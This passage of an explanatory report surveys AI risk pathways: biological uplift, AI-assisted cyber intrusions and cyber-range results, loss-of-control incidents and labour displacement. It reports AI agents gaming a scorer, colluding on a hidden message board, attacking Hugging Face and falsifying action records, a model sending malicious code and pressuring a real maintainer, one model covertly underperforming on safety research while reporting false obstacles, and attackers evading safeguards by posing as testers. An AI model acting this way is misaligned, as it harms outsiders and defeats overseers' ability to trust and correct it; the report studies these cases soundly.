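Sceptics argue that the bottleneck is laboratory work rather than book knowledge. Biologists learn much of their craft by doing it, and this tacit knowledge is hard to convey through a chatbot.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome practical obstacles, but it involves explosives rather than biological weapons, and similar attempts that failed are much less well known.

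The Boston trial partly supports each side. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit skill, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet to help them. Nearly everyone failed at assembling DNA and producing a virus. The participants also had some advantages over an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require them to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Practical skill therefore seems to be a serious obstacle, but more so for some tasks than others, and some people overcome it.

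Another reply grants the sceptics most of their argument. Anthropic points out that the expected harm can be substantial even if few people ever attempt an attack, because a pandemic is so destructive. Estimates of excess deaths from COVID-19 range from 7 to 13 million. If AI added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. This reasoning probably helps explain why, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports, AI leaders so often name a pathogen as their greatest private fear.

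The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a probability that nobody knows. At 1 in 10 million, the expected toll falls to one death a year. This uncertainty is one reason Anterola and colleagues set no numerical limit for biology. Uplift in a laboratory also doesn't raise the risk of an outbreak by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely. The small-chance argument is a good reason to pay for safeguards that cost little. It can't by itself justify very costly ones, because it would support almost any restriction if someone assumed a large enough disaster.

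### Where defenders can break the chain

Filters on models apply at the knowledge stage, and they have improved. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the expert time needed to do so for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. However, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Filters also offer little protection on models with downloadable weights, because users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and disable any monitoring.

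DNA-synthesis screening works at the materials stage, regardless of which AI model the attacker used. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to order the sequence. If the sequence matches and the customer has no good explanation, the company refuses the order.

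Screening has two main weaknesses. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also works better for known agents than for new ones, since a new design may not closely resemble anything on the list, and predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than finding a match.

Outbreak detection begins after a release, when every earlier barrier has failed. Hospitals can report unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can look for pathogens in patients' samples and in sewage. Early warning is valuable because contagious diseases grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, responding 20 days sooner means starting with one thirty-second as many infections. Detection can also work for new agents if laboratories look for unfamiliar genetic material as well as known diseases. It helps much less against a toxin, which doesn't spread from person to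 person. For a pathogen, warning helps only if health services can respond with tests, isolation, treatments and eventually vaccines. Detection and these responses would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so they are worth having even if the sceptics are right about AI.

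## Cyberattacks

Criminals and spies break into computer systems every day, so analysts can study real attacks as well as tests. Most intrusions have four stages: entry, movement through the network, an effect on the victim's systems, and the extortion or damage that follows. AI helps much more with some stages than with others.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker might get in by using a stolen password, tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing program. AI lets one person probe hundreds of organisations at once. It can also make each attempt more likely to succeed, by finding a flaw nobody knew about or imitating a colleague's voice. In the first half of 2026, the security company CrowdStrike saw twice as many intrusions that began with a fraudulent phone call as a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New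 Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*.

The first computer an attacker breaks into is rarely the one they want, so they have to map the network, collect passwords and work up to an administrator account that controls the other machines. AI agents can make this much faster. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an AI agent, it secured its access within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, spreading to other machines, copying their passwords and exporting a database took less than an hour.

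Once the attacker controls the right machines, they can copy data, encrypt it or switch equipment off. This may take only a few commands, so AI helps less at this stage. Making money from the access is still difficult. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the thief, who used AI agents to steal the banks' data in autumn 2026, had to look for buyers and asked Claude to help find suitable groups on the messaging app Telegram. Ransom demands can also fail, because a victim with tested backups can often refuse to pay.

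The physical damage a cyberattack can cause depends on what the targeted computers control. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes the sabotage of refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, which France blames on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Nobody has publicly tied AI to that attack, and a better AI model would not have increased the physical damage possible from sabotaging refrigerators.

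Anterola and colleagues build this unevenness into their calculations by assuming that AI increases the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attack, the chance that each succeeds, but not the harm a successful attack does. Assuming constant harm is reasonable for separate attacks on separate companies. It would be too optimistic if AI let someone attack many hospitals in the same week, because the specialists who restore systems couldn't help all of them at once.

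### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that people or AI agents can attack safely. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on "The Last Ones", the range with the 32-step corporate network that Anterola and colleagues draw on. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to get from first reconnaissance to full control.

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete this range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results, including those for a newer version of Mythos Preview that also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower". In December, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy".

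| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Any model before Mythos Preview | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
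| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts per model, the difference between three completions and six could easily be luck, though the Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to luck. But the first two ranges were small, undefended networks, and AISI gave the agents a way in, so success there is weak evidence of how they would perform against a company with working defences.

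AISI built the Zero Energy range with a US security company to fill that gap. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The goal was to take over the research part of a fictional company's network, and AISI left no deliberate route to it. The network had automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. The models started without login credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

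Zero Energy left out some defenses that would make a real attack harder. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The range also lacked things that would make a real attack easier, such as employees to trick, forgotten old machines, and a human expert steering the agent.

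AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill, but they might do worse against a company with a good security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations not to treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security he commonly sees.

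Existing tests are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, models' time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months by February 2026, whereas a November 2025 estimate had put the doubling time at eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, with near-perfect scores on the longest tasks. High scores need checking, though, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

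### Attacks that people ran with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first documented espionage campaign conducted largely by AI. A group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests. People controlled the strategy while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025).

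In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. They stood out for the software they built around the model, which let an agent chain the stages of an attack together. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work. Such mistakes matter less in an intrusion than in a laboratory, because an attacker can test a password in a second, whereas a novice with the wrong DNA sequence may lose weeks.

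By autumn 2026 attackers no longer had to build that software themselves. ARTEX, a free tool written for authorised security testing, connects to almost any AI model and divides an intrusion among several agents. A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using ARTEX on October 17 and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

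The evidence that AI increased the volume of attacks is therefore good, but the evidence that it made them more successful is weaker. CrowdStrike estimated that the group got into about 140 of its targets but confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine. There is also no figure for how the group would have done without AI. Its methods were familiar. Against a Greek government body, for example, the agent used authentication keys that came from a 2022 file and that the victim had probably never changed.

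The attackers didn't need the best models either. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model. In an alert on November 13, the FBI said such models dominate because they cost little and show no noticeable safeguards when an attacker describes the work as security testing. Stricter filters on Claude or ChatGPT would do little to stop attackers who use these models. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

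The scale of the attacks attributed to ARTEX is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that one campaign gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says that this figure counts attempted sign-ins, which may have failed. On December 4, The New York Times linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions into FBI and US Agriculture Department systems, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says that their full impact is still unclear.

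People still chose the targets in these campaigns and directed the agents when needed. A Google analyst quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* saw no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop. In tests, however, agents have broken into systems without being told to, which is a loss-of-control problem.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Most publicly known software flaws get a number in a shared system called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Some of it comes from VulnCheck and GitHub adding old records.

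Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has stayed steady, so when the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. By mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports 884 for all of 2025. VulnCheck had found fewer than 500 by the end of June, so the monthly pace has more than doubled since then, though better detection could explain part of the increase.

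The percentage is unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number recorded without affecting the number exploited. A flaw added to the exploited list this year may also be several years old. So 1.4% isn't the probability that attackers will exploit a newly published flaw.

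Software makers are fixing far more flaws than they used to. Oracle repaired 1,449 in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and one update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11 in an equivalent update the year before (Business Standard, *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database*, 2026). But someone has to confirm each flaw, write the repair and get customers to install it. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, identified people as the bottleneck in its June forecast (summarised in Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Its forecast of 66,000 flaws for the year was much too low.

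Volunteers who maintain free software are also under pressure. In January the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports were swamping his team. In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped fixed deadlines for repairs. It now tells organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and machines reachable from the internet.

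Some devices will never get a security fix. In March, the manufacturer of a refrigeration controller found in the sabotaged French supermarkets stopped issuing updates. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the device, and someone tried to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's vulnerability database.

That was unusually quick. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation, among flaws that were exploited, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Another company, Recorded Future, puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72. The two companies must be measuring very different things, but both found that attackers were getting faster. AI can't be the only cause, because CrowdStrike observed very fast attacks before frontier AI was used in this kind of research.

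### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People usually argue that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them. Every published patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, and they can use AI to develop a working attack before most customers have installed the patch.

Defenders also have advantages. A software maker has the source code, can search it for flaws before release and may get the strongest models first. Google found 401 of those 433 Chrome flaws itself. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 also suggest an advantage for defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on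 or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%, but it should have risen if AI were helping attackers find flaws before software makers did.

This is decent evidence, but it ends in June and can't include flaws that attackers are keeping secret. Models have improved a good deal since then. In tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems.

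The balance between attackers and defenders probably also changes over time. A new model makes many old flaws easier to find at once, and defenders can't repair them all immediately. Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get a model that is as good. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models with skills like GPT-6.2 Astra's to appear during 2027.

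Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a company's software. The company repairs 100 a month, while new code adds 20. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, 600 flaws will remain for them to find. After about a year, the backlog will be gone, and the company can repair new flaws as they appear. But if new code adds 120 flaws a month, the backlog will keep growing.

In the long run, the answer depends on whether people repair flaws faster than they create them. Large software makers have a good chance of doing so, because they can check new code with AI before releasing it. The prospects are worse for devices that no longer get updates, and for the throwaway programs that AI assistants now write on demand, whose flaws never reach a public database. Better code also doesn't prevent attackers from deceiving employees with fake phone calls. For both periods, the NCSC's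 advice is to keep unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates within hours, and rehearse recovering from attacks that succeed.

### Why the data are better here

Cyberattacks are frequent and leave records. Companies can count security flaws and compare them using shared identification numbers, and decoy systems can log break-in attempts. Investigators have recovered transcripts of attackers instructing their AI agents. Researchers can build a realistic copy of a network, let a model attack it from start to finish, and check objectively whether the attack succeeded.

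AI's risks are harder to measure in the other five pathways than in cyberattacks. Biological trials are slow and can test only harmless parts of an attack. Coups are too rare to estimate their frequency reliably, and nobody can rehearse one in a realistic setting. There have been few serious loss-of-control incidents so far. Economists have plenty of data on jobs and wages but struggle to separate AI's effect from other influences. Changes in belief are hard even to measure.

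Data on cyberattacks is biased because much of it comes from companies that sell protection, and because successful spying may go unrecorded. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence strongest for the total harm from cyberattacks and weakest for how much that harm depends on who has access to a model, which is what a developer deciding on a release most needs to know. Frequent small attacks also provide little evidence about very rare, very large ones. Records of stolen databases don't show how likely an attacker is to shut down a national power grid, or how long engineers would need to restart it.

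## Loss of control

Loss of control on a large scale requires four conditions at once:

1. An AI system pursues something its operators did not want.
2. It is capable enough for that to matter.
3. It has the access it needs to act, such as an internet connection, passwords or money.
4. People fail to notice, or fail to correct it in time.

The conditions are not independent. A more capable system may be able to gain access that nobody gave it or hide its actions, so greater capability can also weaken the barriers of access and oversight. Companies are deliberately raising capability, so added protection has to come from aims, access and oversight.

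### How training can produce the wrong aim

Much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the grader can reward only what it measures. In one experiment, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

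A capable model could learn a far more general shortcut: work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one, so training can't favour the well-intentioned one. When the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, the reward-seeking model scores higher and training favours it.

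To tell the two apart, researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They used documents rather than a plain instruction because a capable model might recognise the instruction as a test.

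They tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second set of tests suggests that the late model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use, but the influence of users and company leaders relative to each other changed little.

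o3 is an old model by now, and these versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe any product. One could even take comfort from the 9%, since the model mostly kept its word when it expected honesty to pay. But honesty of that kind depends on a grader, and in ordinary use there may not be one. Safety training could have the same weakness if it teaches a model which situations reward honesty, and not honesty itself.

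Reward-seeking is also different from seeking power. A model might pursue a high score for its own sake, or it might satisfy its graders to protect some other aim, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The second case would be more dangerous, because the model would have no reason to keep satisfying graders who could no longer affect it.

### Degrees of lost control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a disobedient agent to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, grade events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrive at three grades, which the examples here illustrate:

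- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. An agent might delete a company's database, which staff then restore from a backup.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Agents might spread through the computers of hundreds of hospitals and banks, and engineers might have to shut those systems down for weeks to remove them.
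- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be. An AI system might disable every means of stopping it and go on to cause human extinction.

The boundary between the first two is roughly the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national. The scale leaves out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome is too uncertain to place.

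Other definitions set a single threshold, but the thresholds differ widely. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would class it as loss of control when a system operates beyond the scope its makers intended. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, applies the term only when people have no clear path to regaining control. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 would meet the bill's definition but not the consensus's. Both are probably deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

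### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in.

Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how AI agents there had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and came across one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts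 AI models and datasets.

The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. Within hours they found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool that check. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, whose main purpose was apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

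The case is strong evidence that the first condition can occur outside a contrived experiment, because agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway. The agents were also more capable together than a single agent would have been. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group. Oversight was also poor. The message board stayed active for about five days, and agents looked into altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

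AI agents unconnected to Hugging Face broke into its systems, and California is suing OpenAI over the attack. The investigation examined the agents' conduct, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the damage. It did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The agents' known aims didn't extend much beyond the test, so the case isn't evidence of a long-term plan to gain power. It's also unclear whether the agents would have resisted a shutdown. Many of them stopped at the same time early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. The finer details are less certain than the outline because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts.

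### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

The same month, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

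Mythos 5 was apparently trying to get the flag. It described the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute wasn't yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools to test whether a mistake could explain it. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16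 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. The model also gave many invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, but the researchers found no clearly invalid ones for thinking that he or she was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the task. That would fit with training that rewards results, but they had no access to Anthropic's training process, so the evidence for this connection is indirect.

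They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of the fall from Mythos 5 to later Claude models may reflect better behaviour, but the study can't separate that from better recognition of tests. The later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Astra's figure, by contrast, may be too high, because in 89% of runs the model stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if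 it had taken them as real. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring because the model's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the harm.

The incident doesn't show how Mythos 5 behaves with its safeguards on, or in work unrelated to hacking. The Indian Express reported in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures weren't necessarily specific to cyber incidents. There is some reason to doubt its claim about flagging, because Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident at Anthropic in which, by the company's analysis, one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

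### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, in part because the models were unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious damage unnoticed. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context was very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

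In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also judged the risk to be low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

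The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was removed and the conclusions did not change. The reasoning matters more than the verdict because it rests mostly on the second of the four conditions, capability, which is the one companies are working hardest to increase. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, and each needs a new verdict.

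### Engineering faults or misalignment

There is a good case for treating these incidents as ordinary engineering faults, because in each one people had built a test badly or left it too open. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and failed to isolate them. AISI connected its test to the internet and didn't tell the models to stay off it. Anthropic disclosed four further incidents in which a testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that has been told everything around it is fake is close to following instructions when it attacks what it finds. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. In a letter to Congress, the company blamed the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, though it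 later walked the letter back, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

On this view, the remedies are familiar, such as isolated networks, narrower permissions and working tests. One research result gives the view some theoretical support. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times. On harder problems, the models' wrong answers varied more instead of repeating the same error. The researchers concluded that future AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

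Poor network isolation explains how an agent reached a stranger's computer, but not why it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in the same kinds of scenario, and the rate of attempted deliveries ranged from zero to 60%. The setup can't explain that spread, though the models' awareness of being tested may explain some of it. The mistakes weren't scattered either, since Mythos 5's invalid arguments all favoured continuing and hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked towards a common aim for days. Kinne adds that the scatter result comes from problems with known answers, so it can't settle how models fail in open-ended work. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called that attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

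The two explanations address different conditions for the attacks. Engineering faults gave the agents access, and something in the models led them to use it. Fixing either would have prevented these attacks. For now, isolation is easier to check than a model's aims, but it will be a weaker defence against agents that are better at finding gaps in it. Stix and colleagues also argue that a pure malfunction could cause loss of control even if developers had solved alignment, which makes the fault explanation less reassuring. They consider it highly unlikely that society will never face such a threat, given the commercial pressure to give AI systems more access, but they give no probability for any particular scenario.

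### How this differs from misuse

Most defences against biological and cyber misuse assume a person with bad intentions. A company can vet its customers, a supplier can refuse an order, and the police can arrest someone. None of this works if the threat is a system that the operator installed and gave permissions to, and that may not fear punishment. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend starting with where an operator uses an AI system and what the system can access. Before connecting an agent to a power station's controls, for instance, the operator would ask whether the task needs that connection, and then grant only the permissions the task requires.

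Testing a model is also harder than examining a DNA sequence, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic accepts that its models may do this more consistently than researchers realise, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse, so that its developer underestimates its abilities.

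Underperformance can be hard to detect even in real work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when doing safety research, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as work on capabilities. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic. One of its researchers suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. Whatever the reason, the behaviour would slow the research meant to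 catch problems of this kind.

Investigating an incident therefore means examining the model's training as well as its actions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and by then the developer may already be using a successor trained in much the same way.

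## Economic harm

AI could cause economic harm without an attack or a malfunction. In one hypothetical case, an insurance company employs 40 clerks to answer letters about claims. An AI system can answer most of the letters for less money than the clerks, even after the company pays someone to check its work, so the company stops replacing clerks who leave. Its rivals do the same. After a few years there are far fewer of these jobs, and the remaining clerks find it harder to get a raise because other employers aren't hiring and their own could manage without them.

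Whether the clerks end up worse off depends on what happens to the savings. If premiums fall and customers spend the difference on things that people still make, the clerks may find work that pays as well. If the savings go to shareholders and the only available jobs pay less, the clerks could lose income for the rest of their careers, unless the government makes up the loss through taxes and benefits.

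### Displaced tasks and new ones

Economists usually study automation by task, because most jobs consist of many tasks and a machine rarely takes over all of them at once. When a machine takes over a task, employers need less labour for it, an effect called displacement. Displacement can be offset if customers buy more of a product once it becomes cheaper, or if people find work in tasks that didn't exist before.

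If AI halves the labour needed to make something, sales must double to keep the same number of people employed. Sales of custom software could double, because many small businesses want it but can't afford it, but the number of insurance claims to process won't, because it depends on how many people have accidents.

New tasks have sustained employment in the past, but *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) stresses that they don't appear automatically. It cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that industrial robots substantially disrupted labour markets in the places that adopted them, and that task displacement explains a material share of US wage inequality. An economy can therefore adapt as a whole while particular towns and occupations do not. The paper also argues against judging the outcome by the number of jobs alone, since work gives people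 status, skills, company and bargaining power as well as money.

### If AI can do nearly every task

Displaced workers have always been able to move to something that machines couldn't do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen if that stopped being true. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute", including physical work done through machines. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

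He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, does not. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people to do it would limit growth. Humans may keep doing some supplementary work.

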